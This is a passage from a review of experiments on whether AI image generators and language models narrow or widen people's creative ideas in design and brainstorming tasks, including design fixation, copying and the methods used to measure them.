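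Looking at many generated images didn't always have this effect. One participant went through eight rounds, starting with prompts such as "dragon", and by the fourth had settled on the idea of intelligence. This led to a robot modelled on Einstein, which the participant then dropped for an abstract design that didn't resemble the example. The final sketch still drew on Midjourney's images, but the participant had considered several quite different directions first.

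The researchers describe individual cases of displacement but don't count how many people it affected. The group averages offer a rough check. If most AI users had kept redrawing a single image, their sketches would have fallen into far fewer kinds than those of people without AI, but both groups produced about two kinds for every three sketches. Displacement may have affected only a few people, or people without AI may have been just as likely to keep redrawing an idea of their own.

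Displacement may not be specific to AI either. The researchers matched pictures to sketches only for the Midjourney group, but someone could also copy a face they found on Google.

### No group received AI text

Both tool groups looked at pictures, so the experiment can't show whether pictures cause more fixation than words. Testing this would require a fourth group that got written ideas from a language model, such as "a lighthouse that leans in to listen". Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to text.

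Adding such a group would not be enough if researchers kept the same fixation score, because it counts visible features. Someone who reads "a friendly robot" has to invent its arms and legs, while someone who sees a picture of one can copy them. The person given text could therefore score lower despite being just as fixated on robots. A fair comparison would also need to measure whether people keep to the same underlying idea.

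### Follow-up experiments

No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with the same groups, task and fixation score. *Behavioral differentiation during the AIGC image generation waiting period* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) compared how four activities during the wait for an AI image affected the creativity of 60 design students. That comparison can't show whether the image itself causes fixation. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues have since compared typed prompts with sketched ones, which tests different ways of using AI rather than whether to use it.

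Lin and Xie (2026), in *Stimulating or constraining creativity?*, came closer to the original comparison. They asked 41 second-year product-design students to design chairs without help, with Baidu's image search, and with Doubao, a chatbot that generates text and images. Three experts rated the designs without knowing which method the students had used. The students did better on divergent thinking with the traditional methods, although they felt that AI supported their creativity more.

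This fits the earlier finding that AI didn't improve on working alone, but the order of the tasks makes the result hard to interpret. Every student thought of chairs unaided first, then with image search, and then with AI, so by the third round they may have used up their best ideas or become tired. Most of them (25 of 41) had also never used generative AI for design ideas.

In Lin's (2026) *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation*, 32 design students worked on the same brief both with and without AI text and images, in varied order to avoid order effects. Expert raters scored the unaided ideas higher for innovation and proposed solutions, and the AI-assisted ideas higher for framing the problem and explaining the mechanism. Because the students received text and images together, the experiment can't separate their effects. In a study of mascot design, Ardhianto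 and Aquirel found no evidence that ideation with AI images was better than conventional methods.

*GenAI and Search Tools in Design Education* (Xia, Qi and Jin, 2026) used three groups much like the original ones, but its results were more favourable to AI. Forty-five industrial design students had 160 minutes to design a wooden toy for training older people's memory and thinking. Fifteen had no tool, 15 used the image-sharing site Pinterest, and 15 used Midjourney. Ten experts, who didn't know which group each design came from, rated the designs from both tool groups as more original than those made without a tool. The Midjourney group's designs were rated the most original, but they were also the least usable and feasible.

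The students' records are less favourable to Midjourney. Its users revised their prompts less than Pinterest users revised their searches, and relied more heavily on single images. But Pinterest users copied more literally, which again suggests that fixation isn't unique to AI.

Each student submitted only one sketch, so Xia and colleagues could not measure the range of anyone's ideas. A student who settled early on one striking image could still receive a high score for originality. The longer session may also have helped, since prompting takes up a much smaller share of 160 minutes than of 20. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* also has a favourable result, reporting that AI eased fixation at the ideation stage.

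## Why do some experiments find that image generators widen ideas?

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that provide some of the most favourable evidence for image generators. Designers who used a generator for ideation tried more ideas, and judges rated their drafts as more novel. But the judges usually saw only one draft per person, and the researchers did not measure copying, so the results don't directly contradict the increase in fixation found in the chatbot-avatar experiment.

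### Posters and advertisements

In the first experiment, 192 students each designed a poster to promote a rural county in southeast China. Eighty-four studied design, and the rest studied fields such as communication and marketing. Everyone first saw photos, news articles and examples of poster ideas. They then spent about 10 minutes brainstorming and sketching (ideation) and about 27 minutes turning their preferred idea into a finished poster (implementation).

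The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups and let them use Stable Diffusion V1.1, an early image generator, during ideation, implementation, both stages or neither. Three design professionals rated the work from each stage on a scale from 1 to 7. Drafts made with AI scored 76% higher for novelty, 24% higher for relevance and 97% higher for complexity. These percentages look large partly because the scores were low. The average draft scored only 1.7 for novelty, so the gain was about one point. Design students and other students benefited about equally.

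The size of the gain is uncertain, because two groups with the same tool during ideation had different results. Novelty rose by 1.3 points among students who had AI only for ideation and by 0.8 points among those who would also have it for implementation. Hou and colleagues suggest that the second group may have used AI less at first because they expected to have it later, though chance may also have contributed to the difference.

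The second experiment took place in a real competition to advertise a farm product from a low-income area. It used the same four groups, with 120 professional designers and a newer generator, Midjourney V6.1. AI raised the ratings after ideation by 2.3 to 2.7 points on all three scales.

### What the videos measured

The researchers recorded participants' screens and counted the ideas that each person tried during ideation:

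| Average number of ideas tried | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design students | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Other students | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Professionals | 1.9 | 3.7 |

Most people in every group took only one idea into the next stage.

Hou and colleagues conclude that AI reduced fixation. They argue that people usually look for ideas close to what they already know, and become attached to ideas they have worked hard on. A generator can show them combinations they wouldn't have thought of, and an image that took little effort is easier to abandon.

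This is plausible, but the count measures fluency, not variety, so three ideas could be three similar posters of the same mountain. The researchers also didn't report how closely the drafts resembled the example posters, which would have been a more direct test of fixation.

The published estimates imply that students with AI tried about 50% more ideas but also spent roughly 80% more time on ideation, so they didn't try ideas any faster. AI may have encouraged them to keep going, which would be a benefit when people can decide when to stop. The avatar experiment had a fixed time limit, so its participants couldn't work for longer.

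### Why were experts slower in implementation?

The results for implementation were less favourable. Design students who had AI only at this stage took 57% longer (about 12 minutes) than design students without it, and their posters did not improve reliably. Non-design students improved on all three scales without taking noticeably longer.

Hou and colleagues attribute the difference to the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method keeps someone from finding a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins described it in 1942. In later studies, researchers gave expert chess players positions they could win with either a well-known five-move sequence or a less familiar three-move one. Most chose the familiar sequence and missed the shorter one. Experts in such studies often believe they are still looking for something better.

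Trained designers have their own routines for turning a sketch into a finished design, such as drawing, shading and then refining the lines. An image generator skips these steps and returns a complete picture, which the designer has to fit into that routine. To measure this conflict, the researchers counted how often people added or edited elements of their posters. Design students who had AI only for implementation averaged 17.5 revisions, compared with 12.2 for those without AI. With only about 20 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

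The professionals showed a similar pattern. Those who had AI only for implementation took almost 15 minutes longer than those without AI, and made 16.3 revisions compared with 13.0. They also said the work differed more from their usual routine.

These findings show that AI disrupted experts' work, but they are weak evidence of an Einstellung effect. In the chess studies, the researchers knew a better solution existed, but here nobody established that working with the generator was better, so the designers may have been right to prefer their own methods. People also revise an image many times when it has a lot of mistakes.

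Experts who had AI during both stages were not reliably slower than those without it. If experts' habits were the main problem, this group should have struggled too. Perhaps it is hard to get a generator to reproduce an idea the designer has already developed without it. Someone who starts from a generated image doesn't have this problem.

It is also possible that experts gained in creativity. Among the professionals, AI during implementation raised novelty by an estimated 0.60 points, close to the 0.62 for students outside design, but the professionals' estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

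### More creative but no more useful

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, also found that using AI made designs look more creative. They asked 36 people, mostly novice designers, to make social media advertisements for a university research group. Each participant worked for 25 minutes with ChatGPT and 25 minutes without AI, and the order varied. Without AI, they could use programs such as Photoshop and search for stock images. The published paper says that ChatGPT used the image generator DALL-E 3, while an earlier version, *Creativity in the Age of AI* (Fu, Han and colleagues, 2024), says DALL-E 2.

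Five members of the research group and 155 online volunteers rated the advertisements without knowing which ones involved AI. Both groups found the AI-assisted designs more creative and weirder, but no more useful. With AI, the members' average rating rose from 3.5 to 3.9 out of 7 for creativity and from 3.5 to 4.3 for weirdness. They liked the bright colours but called some of the designs "too busy". Of the 36 participants, 17 chose an AI-assisted advertisement as their best.

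Each person submitted only one or two advertisements per session, too few to measure their range of ideas. Fu and colleagues also tested participants' divergent thinking after each session by asking them to list unusual uses for everyday objects. AI made no overall difference, but the 12 people who had never designed with AI before listed more uses after the AI session (14.3 against 12.5), and more kinds of use. This was one of several subgroup comparisons, so the result may be due to chance. The test also measures how people think after using AI, which may differ from how widely they explore while using it.

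### Working with AI, a colleague or pictures

*Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design ideation on Designers' cognitive load* (Fu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared help from AI, another designer, and a set of images on the same design problem. Participants found ideation less mentally demanding with AI than with another designer. Ratings of novelty and of how well the design solved the problem were also higher with AI, but this was only a trend.

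When participants developed their concepts further, AI and the prepared images both reduced their workload. The prepared images helped more with solving the problem, while AI helped more with novelty and detail.

Eye tracking showed that people's gaze travelled a shorter distance during ideation when they used AI. Fu, Zhong and colleagues interpret this as a more efficient visual search. The shorter distance could equally mean that people settled on something sooner, as one would expect if they were fixated.

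### A narrower search for inspiration

Studies that look at how people search for inspiration are less favourable to AI. Yang, Ma and Xiao (2025), in *A Comparative Study on the Impact of AIGC and Traditional Inspiration Sources*, asked 12 master's students in design to think aloud while they developed ideas, such as devices people could wear on Mars. Six used Midjourney and six used Pinterest. In the same amount of time, the Midjourney users selected 76 images as inspiration and the Pinterest users 241.

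Pinterest users often moved to a new area once they had found something useful, while Midjourney users kept refining their prompts in the same direction. The difference in the number of images partly reflects how many each tool displays, and Pinterest users often chose pictures without considering how these related to their design. Still, the AI users' search was more focused, which you wouldn't expect if AI simply widened people's ideas.

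Four of the six Midjourney users were dissatisfied because the images didn't match what they had in mind. But some of them got ideas from the unexpected results, whereas images that closely matched their prompts didn't inspire them. With only six people per group, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a generator widens someone's search mainly when it returns something they didn't ask for.

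Ranscombe, Tan and colleagues (2024) found a similar lack of range in the images themselves. Inspiration boards made with AI contained plenty of images, but these were less diverse than the images people collected by traditional methods.

*DesignAID* tries to avoid this problem by having a language model propose a range of ideas in words before an image generator illustrates them. The 87 designers who tested it found these images more inspiring than image search results. The approach is promising because the variety no longer depends on what the user thinks to type, but finding the images inspiring doesn't prove that the designers explored more widely.

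### Four differences between the experiments

The table compares the avatar experiment with the studies that found higher creativity ratings with AI.

| Task | Example shown first | Work judged | Participants | Could the final work include AI images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot avatars | A robot for the same brief | Every sketch | 60 students from various fields | No |
| County posters | Ideas for posters | Usually one draft, then one poster | 192 students, 84 of them in design | Yes |
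| Farm-product advertisements | Photos and articles about the product | Usually one draft, then one advertisement | 120 professionals | Yes |
| Social media advertisements | Advertisements on another topic | One or two per session | 36 people, mostly novices | Yes |
| Wooden toys | None reported | One sketch | 45 industrial design students | No |

The example drawing of a robot may have affected the avatar experiment by leading people to ask Midjourney for more robots. Without it, the generator might have given people new starting points instead of reinforcing the one they had. But this is conjecture, since none of these experiments compared people who saw an example with people who didn't. The poster study also shows that AI can raise creativity ratings even when people have seen an example, though its participants may also have copied the example posters.

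There is better evidence that the results depend on whether researchers judge one work or a set of ideas. In the toy experiment by Xia and colleagues, the Midjourney group got the highest ratings for originality but explored less than the Pinterest group. A generator can therefore lead someone to an original idea while reducing how much they explore. However, nobody has both rated each person's best idea and measured the variety of all their ideas.

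Experiments have tested more directly whether AI helps only novices or only experts, and this hypothesis doesn't explain the conflicting results. In the poster study, design students and other students benefited about equally during ideation, and in the second experiment professionals benefited too. Expertise changed the effect of AI only during implementation.

Other differences between people may matter more. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of image-generation tool on designers' cognitive styles and design performance*, had 28 designers both sketch and use image generators. When using AI, designers with the "Treasure Hunter" cognitive style did best on novelty, variety and fluency. Those with the "Focused Prober" style, which earlier research associates with experts, did worse. The researchers could not assign these styles at random, so the styles may not have caused the differences.

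Generated images might also help people who struggle to visualize things. Lebron Flores and Moacdieh (2026) tested this in *AI-generated inspiration for the design process* with nonprofessionals who drew rough screen layouts. AI samples gave them some inspiration but made the process less pleasant, and the results for quality were mixed.

In the poster and advertisement studies, people could also use AI images in the work they submitted, so judges may have been rating the quality of the generated images as well as the person's idea. A draft with a detailed generated image will probably look more complex than one sketched in a few minutes. This fits the students' results, where AI raised complexity much more than relevance.

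After ideation, professionals who had used AI only at that stage were 2.7 points ahead on novelty and 2.3 points ahead on relevance. Once everyone had finished their designs, those leads had shrunk to about 1.6 and about 1.0 points. Part of the professionals' early advantage may therefore also have come from fidelity, though people who start with higher scores have less room to improve.

Fidelity can't explain everything, because the students in the toy experiment drew their designs by hand and the Midjourney group's designs were still rated the most original. Researchers could separate the two effects by having someone redraw every draft in the same plain style before the judges see it, but this wasn't done in any of these experiments.

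A better generator is unlikely to explain the conflict either. The students' drafts improved with Stable Diffusion V1.1, which is older than the Midjourney V4 used in the avatar experiment. The professionals gained more with Midjourney V6.1, possibly because the model was better, but they were also more skilled than the students and had a different task.

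## Does text from a language model also narrow what people think of?

In some experiments, people who used a language model covered a narrower range of ideas, and in others a wider one. In one of the larger experiments, finished ideas had no clear effect on people's range, while general advice on how to find ideas narrowed it. If concrete detail were the main cause of fixation, one would expect the opposite.

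### Design students with ChatGPT

Krajcer, Schut and colleagues (2026), in *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation*, asked 35 second-year user-experience design students to each develop six concepts for a shared space, such as a meeting place for citizens, developers and government. The students worked at home over two weeks in 2024, developing three concepts without generative AI and then three with ChatGPT 3.5, the free version at the time.

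Two professional designers rated the concepts without knowing which ones involved ChatGPT. The median rating was 3.25 out of 5 without ChatGPT and 3.37 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Like other creativity ratings, these don't measure how varied a student's three concepts were.

The students also rated how widely they had explored, and they agreed about equally with and without ChatGPT that they had generated a lot of ideas, looked at unconventional inspirations and approached the problem from multiple perspectives. But each was a single rating on a five-point scale, and with 35 students the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

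The students had a worse experience working with ChatGPT. Their median rating for creative stimulation fell from 4 to 3 and their energy from 3 to 2, and they felt less engaged. Their confidence in having found creative ideas stayed at 4 after the unaided round but fell to 3 after the ChatGPT round. The ChatGPT round always came second, to keep the model's suggestions out of the unaided work, so some of this decline may be due to tiredness after three concepts for the same brief.

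The students' comments and chat transcripts suggest how ChatGPT might have held them back. Thirty students asked it for a detailed concept, mostly by entering the brief or their own design question. Eight described copying and pasting the result, and eleven complained that similar ideas kept coming back. One typed, "please get out of the box already". Another wanted "random nonsense" as inspiration, but found the client's requirements too specific for that and asked for a complete concept instead. Some students said writing a usable prompt forced them to narrow their thinking too early, much as some participants in the chatbot-avatar experiment got stuck on the words of the brief. Other students liked having many directions to skim.

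*ChatGPT and ideation* (Krajcer, 2024), the master's thesis behind the article, concludes that ChatGPT may narrow exploration. The comments support this, but the students' ratings of their own exploration do not.

In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026), 20 programmers solved two problems with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running GPT-4.1, and two with no outside help. With the assistant, they spent much less time generating ideas and had fewer "aha" moments, but their solutions contained a similar number of unique ideas. Programmers who thought of an approach themselves and used the model to write or check the code had more creative moments and more diverse solutions than those who relied on it for the approach. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more inventive ones may have preferred to come up with their own approaches.

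### An AI partner or a human one

Lai, Luchini and colleagues (2026) report in *Creative or Uncreative Partner* that people come up with a narrower range of ideas with a language model than with another person. They randomly assigned participants to work with another person (68 pairs) or with GPT-4o (72 pairs). The partners took turns listing unusual uses for everyday objects and writing a short story, and alternated who went first.

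McAuliffe's *Q&A* (2026), a Penn State news service interview with two of the researchers, Clin Lai and Roger Beaty, gives figures for the first task. Human pairs found about 10 uses per object, and people with GPT-4o about 12. The model's ideas were roughly four times as long as people's, at 13 words against three. The pairs with AI also seemed more original, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers took length into account. To take an invented example, "a doorstop" and "a doorstop carved like a sleeping cat for a child's bedroom" are the same basic use for a brick, but the second is likely to look more original.

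The human pairs' ideas were also further apart in meaning. The difference remained when the researchers compared only the participants' own ideas, without their partners' contributions, so the model's repetitiveness can't account for all of it. Ideas became more varied in both groups as the session went on, but the increase was larger and steadier between two people. On average, then, people working with GPT-4o still widened their search, but more slowly.

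This comparison did not include people who worked alone, so GPT-4o may have narrowed people's ideas, or a human partner may have widened them while the model had no effect. Beaty points out that people draw on their own unusual experiences, which would favour the second possibility. Lai suggests that participants may have been less engaged with the AI. Neither Beaty's explanation nor Lai's requires fixation, and the distances between ideas can't show whether anyone was sticking to the model's suggestions.

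Studies conflict on whether other kinds of collaboration with AI lead to work that is judged more creative. *Group-AI collaboration enhances creativity performance* (2026) reports that groups who worked with AI produced the most original and useful work. *Sequential Human-AI Collaboration Impairs Narrative Creativity in University Students*, a randomised trial in which 112 students wrote stories in two stages, reports that collaboration with AI impaired creativity.

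### Ideas, strategies and questions

If detail causes fixation, a hint should narrow people's ideas less than a finished suggestion does. Researchers have paid little attention to this difference. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covers 61 studies, and in 46 of them all the ideas came from the model. None explored how to adjust the balance between ideas that people can use directly and ideas meant to stimulate their own.

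In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) compared giving people ideas with giving them strategies. They gave 460 people two minutes at a time to think of creative uses for objects such as a tyre or a pair of trousers. In each of three rounds, one group saw seven uses that GPT-4o had listed for the object. Another saw seven strategies based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist with steps such as substituting, combining and adapting. A third group had no help. The researchers used embeddings to measure how far apart each person's ideas were.

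People who saw the strategies came up with more similar ideas than people who saw finished ideas or had no help. The ideas in those last two groups were about equally varied.

One reason may be that people hardly used the finished ideas. They could have submitted all seven ideas on the screen but wrote only about five per round, and these scored almost half a point lower for originality, on a five-point scale, than the seven they were shown. Kumar and colleagues suspect from these counts and scores that participants preferred to think of their own ideas, but did not check how many of the listed uses people had copied.

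The strategies also differed from the ideas in more than how abstract they were. An abstract hint such as "something for the garden" leaves people free to think however they like, whereas a strategy gives them a method to follow. Someone who tries to combine every object with something else may end up with similar combinations. Strategies take time to read and apply too, and people who had them wrote fewer ideas. The experiment is good evidence that text can narrow people's range without supplying any answers, but weaker evidence about the effect of abstraction.

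Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, got a different result with questions. They asked 486 people for a new use for car parts such as cameras, sensors and speakers. In three of the five groups, each person wrote a first idea alone and then developed it with GPT-4.1. For one group the model simply rewrote the idea. For another it suggested three alternatives, and later three ways to develop the chosen one. In the third it offered facts and analogies, then asked questions. The researchers compared each idea, before and after this help, with the average first idea in the same group:

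| Help from the model | Change in distance from the average first idea |
|---|---|
| Rewrote the idea | −0.09 |
| Made suggestions | −0.03 |
| Asked questions | +0.07 |

A negative number means that people moved closer to what others had already thought of, and a positive number means that they moved away. The rewritten ideas were longer and in the model's prose, which may explain part of their shift. But length alone can't explain the pattern, because people also expanded their ideas after the questions and moved in the other direction.

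Twenty conversations examined from each group were consistent with these numbers. When the model rewrote their idea, 90% of people accepted the new version without developing it further. When it made suggestions, 25% added nothing and 55% made only minor additions, typically features the model had already mentioned. When it asked questions, 60% developed their idea substantially. One person first proposed using car cameras for video calls, then turned the idea into a system for detecting threats after the model mentioned that such cameras can see in low light and infrared.

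Maier and colleagues think the suggestions caused fixation because they were fully worked out and left no room for interpretation. But questions had no advantage over suggestions in their second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students. As a group, the ideas of people who got suggestions were about one standard deviation more diverse than rewritten ideas, while the ideas of people who got questions were only 0.4 standard deviations more diverse. The researchers propose that inventing a product makes people think about real needs, so that suggestions inspire them instead of causing fixation. If so, the harm in the first experiment came partly from the task, and finished suggestions don't always cause fixation.

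Each person in these experiments submitted a single idea, so the results don't measure how varied one person's ideas are. These results and those for the strategies in Kumar and colleagues' experiment give little reason to expect that abstract text reliably narrows ideas less than concrete text does.

### What remains without the AI

After the three assisted rounds, Kumar and colleagues had everyone play the video game Snake for a minute and then think of uses for a new object without help. People who had seen strategies still came up with more similar and less original ideas than people who had never had help. Those who had seen finished ideas didn't differ reliably from either group in how varied their ideas were, and they found the last round easier than the other two groups did.

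It isn't clear why the effect lasted. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people hadn't absorbed the strategies well enough to use them alone, or that they may have learned them but then applied the same ones to each object. The second explanation fits the finding that people in this group had a weak tendency to repeat their own ideas from earlier rounds. Reusing strategies this way would be closer to the Einstellung effect seen in chess players than to copying an example.

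Guidance also hurt later performance in the researchers' second experiment, which used word puzzles like the one with "apple", "house" and "family". Among 640 people, some saw GPT-4o's answer to each puzzle, some saw words associated with each of the three clues, and some had no help. On later puzzles without AI, people who had seen associated words scored about 11 percentage points lower than those who had no help. Blocked memories are an unlikely cause, because the later puzzles used different words. These puzzles have one correct answer, though, so the result concerns problem solving more than the range of ideas.

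In a longer experiment, ChatGPT widened people's ideas while they used it and left no sign of narrowing afterwards. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, asked 61 college students to spend up to three minutes a day listing uses for an everyday object. Half of them had ChatGPT 4.0 from the second day to the sixth. Nobody had it on the first or seventh day, or in a follow-up a month later. The researchers counted how many categories each student's ideas covered:

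| Average number of categories | Without ChatGPT | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, no AI | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Days 2 to 6, ChatGPT for one group | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Day 7, no AI | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Day 30, no AI | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences were reliable only while one group had ChatGPT. They agree with the hand count by Anderson and colleagues, in which ChatGPT users also covered more categories. The gain vanished on the first day without ChatGPT, so the extra categories probably came from the model rather than from a change in how the students searched for ideas. The novelty results after a month are unclear because the text reports no difference, but one table shows a significant advantage for the former ChatGPT users. Similarity between different students' ideas did persist, but it doesn't measure the range of each student's ideas.

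The type of help may explain why six minutes with strategies had an after-effect on the range of people's ideas while five days with ChatGPT showed none. The students could ask ChatGPT directly for uses, and in Kumar and colleagues' experiment finished ideas had no reliable after-effect on range either. The ChatGPT experiment was also smaller and could have missed a modest loss.

### Copying and narrowing

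Most of these experiments infer fixation, if they find any, from a lack of variety. Measuring it directly requires comparing what people write with what the model suggested. Maier and colleagues did this for a sample of conversations, and Krajcer and colleagues report the students' own accounts of copying. Kumar and colleagues measured only how much people's ideas differed, and Lai and Beaty describe results of the same kind.

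*Timing Matters* (2025) measures this narrowing most directly. In the study, 60 writers listed supporting ideas for a text. One group used a language model from the start, and the other thought alone first. The first group's ideas were closer to the model's (average similarity 0.90, compared with 0.65). Some of the overlap in the second group is probably coincidence, since those writers had started their lists before they saw any suggestions. A researcher without such a comparison would count all such overlap as copying.

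Despite the greater overlap, writers who started with the model did not have detectably less diverse ideas. They wrote fewer ideas, 3.9 on average against 5.6, but this difference could be due to chance. People can evidently stay close to a model's suggestions without a clear loss of range, perhaps because the suggestions are varied enough. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the strategies reduced people's range without giving them any ideas to copy.

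## Do AI images fix ideas more than AI text when the two are compared directly?

Few experiments have given some people AI text and others AI images for the same task. In *Sketching with generative AI*, the closest to a direct comparison, Liu and colleagues found that people moved further from their first idea after reading a sentence from GPT-4 than after seeing a picture from DALL-E. But the experiment didn't measure whether people resisted the AI's suggestion, which is different from moving away from their own idea.

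### Drawing time, infinity and trust

Liu and colleagues ran the experiment online between late 2024 and January 2025. They recruited 80 people, who needed no artistic skill, and analysed the results of 76. The three concepts to draw were time, infinity and trust, chosen because people tend to fall back on familiar symbols for them. For each concept, participants went through the same steps:

1. They drew the concept in black lines on a blank digital canvas, with no time limit, and wrote a caption explaining the drawing. The instructions asked for unconventional ideas and allowed no words in the drawing.
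2. They clicked a button for AI inspiration. One randomly chosen group got a sentence of up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from GPT-4, and the other got a black-and-white line drawing from DALL-E.
3. They drew the same concept again and wrote a new caption. The AI's suggestion stayed on the screen, but they were free to ignore it.

Both models worked from the person's first caption and nearly the same instructions, which were to judge whether the idea was conventional and then suggest something creative.

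GPT-4 scored the originality of each drawing from 1 to 10, based on its theme and caption. To measure how far people had moved from their first drawing, the researchers converted both drawings into vectors with two other models, CLIP and VGG16. CLIP was trained on pictures paired with text, so its vectors mainly reflect what a picture is about. VGG16 is an image-recognition network, and the vectors taken from it here reflect edges and shapes. A third model compared the two captions.

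The table gives the F value for each comparison between the groups. F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation among people within them, and would be around 1 if there were no real difference. The last column gives a rough estimate of the difference in standard deviations, assuming that the groups were the same size.

| Change from first to second drawing | F | Approximate difference between groups |
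|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's creativity score | 43.36 | 1.5 |
| Meaning of the drawings (CLIP) | 11.45 | 0.8 |
| Meaning of the captions | 16.42 | 0.9 |
| Edges and shapes (VGG16) | 1.28 | 0.3, could easily be chance |

The two groups' first drawings had similar creativity scores. After the AI's suggestion, scores rose clearly among people who had read a sentence but hardly changed among those who had seen a picture. The sentence group's drawings and captions also changed more in meaning.

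Liu and colleagues had preregistered a prediction of this result. They argue that a sentence disrupts the learned link between a concept and its usual symbol, while a picture may strengthen it. They also conclude that the sentences changed what people drew more than how the drawings looked, because the groups differed on CLIP but not on VGG16.

That second conclusion goes too far. It describes the visual features as stable, but the test only compared how much those features changed in each group. Both groups' drawings may have changed a lot in appearance. With 76 people, the result is also compatible with a difference between the groups of up to about 0.7 standard deviations, almost as large as the difference in meaning.

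### Did the pictures hold people back?

Nobody in the experiment drew a second time without AI, a limitation that Liu and colleagues don't discuss. The image group's creativity scores stayed about the same, but without that comparison we can't tell whether AI images caused fixation. They did if people normally improve on a second attempt because they have already used the obvious symbol. Otherwise, the images had no effect and the AI text helped. The paper's title, which credits text but not images with reducing fixation, is consistent with both explanations.

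Another problem is that the distances measure how far people moved from their own first drawing, not how close they came to the AI's suggestion. Suppose someone draws an hourglass for time, GPT-4 suggests a tree whose rings unroll into a road, and the person draws exactly that. Another person draws an hourglass, gets a picture of an hourglass with a road inside it, and copies the picture. Both have copied the AI, but the first gets a much higher distance score. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues would call this fixation displacement.

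People who read GPT-4's sentences reported more influence from the AI than people who saw DALL-E's pictures (F = 13.31). Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with the sentence group's higher creativity, but it is also some evidence that people simply followed the sentences. The researchers could check this by comparing each person's second caption with GPT-4's sentence, or with a plain description of DALL-E's picture.

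The image group also reported less influence, which makes it harder to argue that the pictures caused fixation, because a picture that someone ignored can't have fixed their ideas. But people may not notice when a picture influences them, so their reports don't settle this.

### Were the suggestions equally good?

The two models had similar instructions, but the image generator may have been less able to follow them. A language model can recognize that an hourglass is a conventional symbol and propose something else, while an image generator given a caption about an hourglass may just draw one. If this happened often, the experiment compared new ideas in text with illustrations of the old ones, and its result is weak evidence about how words and pictures themselves differ in their effect.

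Liu and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that the pictures may have lacked novelty, and that plain line art may have been less engaging than the images people usually see. They think this could have made the pictures reinforce conventional ideas. It could also have made them less fixating than ordinary AI images, if a polished finish encourages fixation. The experiment can't show which, because every picture was in the same style.

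Because the suggestions developed the user's own idea, the study also partly resembles research on textual and visual concretisations, such as *Agency Configurations in Generative AI Ideation*. An AI that responds to a brief without knowing the user's first idea might have a different effect.

### Who judged the drawings?

GPT-4 wrote the sentences and also scored the results. Liu and colleagues warn that language models may give familiar ideas higher creativity scores. They don't mention a more specific risk. People in the sentence group wrote their second captions with GPT-4's words in front of them, and if they borrowed its phrases, GPT-4 may have scored their captions higher for resembling its own writing. Borrowed phrases would also increase the distance between a person's two captions.

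Human ratings partly support GPT-4's scores. Three students rated all 480 drawings and agreed well with one another, and 18 other people rated 80 drawings each. Their average ratings correlated with GPT-4's at 0.71 for the first drawings and 0.73 for the second. This shows that GPT-4's scores were reasonable overall, but a correlation of 0.73 leaves almost half the variation unexplained, so GPT-4 could still have favoured the sentence group. The raters also read the captions, so good wording may have raised their ratings as well as GPT-4's.

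Liu and colleagues used GPT-4's scores for the main analysis because most of the human raters had seen only some of the drawings. Three students had rated all of them, so repeating the comparison with only their ratings would have been a useful check.

The CLIP result is the best evidence in the study because it comes from the drawings alone, so the wording of the captions can't have affected it. It is less dramatic than the creativity result, but it means that a sentence probably moves people further from a conventional symbol than a simple picture based on their own description does. It doesn't show that people given a sentence explored more widely, because each person drew each concept only twice.

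### ChatGPT, Midjourney, both or neither

A smaller experiment, reported in *How Generative AI Supports Human in Conceptual Design* (2025), gave a more favourable impression of images. Chen, Song and colleagues divided 20 novice designers into four groups of five. One group used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, one used Midjourney, one used both and one used neither. In May and June 2023, each person spent 20 minutes designing a baby chair and 20 minutes designing a set of musical bricks, which produced 40 designs. Five professional designers rated each design from 1 to 7, and participants rated the AI they had used.

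| Average rating | Neither | ChatGPT | Midjourney | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the designs | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Range of functions in a design | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Overall score | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Participants' rating of the variety of ideas | 3.4 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

People without AI rated the variety of their own ideas, while the others rated the variety of the AI's.

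Designs made with Midjourney, alone or together with ChatGPT, were reliably more novel than those made without AI. But the researchers found no reliable difference between Midjourney and ChatGPT, and groups of five are too small to establish one. If one person in the Midjourney group scored two points higher just because they were a better designer, the group's average would rise by 0.4, or about two thirds of its lead over ChatGPT in novelty. More judges wouldn't help, because they would still be rating the same five people's work.

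The overall scores are also flawed. They average five ratings, including one for cost, where a high rating meant that a design would be expensive. Being expensive therefore raised a design's overall score. Reversing the cost rating removes Midjourney's small overall lead over ChatGPT. All three AI groups then average 4.03, and people without AI average 3.78.

The groups also used the tools for different things. Almost half of the ChatGPT prompts (31 of 64) were about defining the problem, such as what parents need from a baby seat. The largest share of Midjourney prompts (20 of 50) was about generating ideas. One participant started with "baby chair, cute, bright colors". A difference between the groups could therefore come from what participants asked for rather than from whether they got text or images.

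People with both tools always used ChatGPT first. One of them mostly copied ChatGPT's results into Midjourney, and found that the two models interpreted the same commands differently. This group got the highest novelty ratings, which might suggest that developing an idea in words before seeing it helps, but with five people the result might also be luck.

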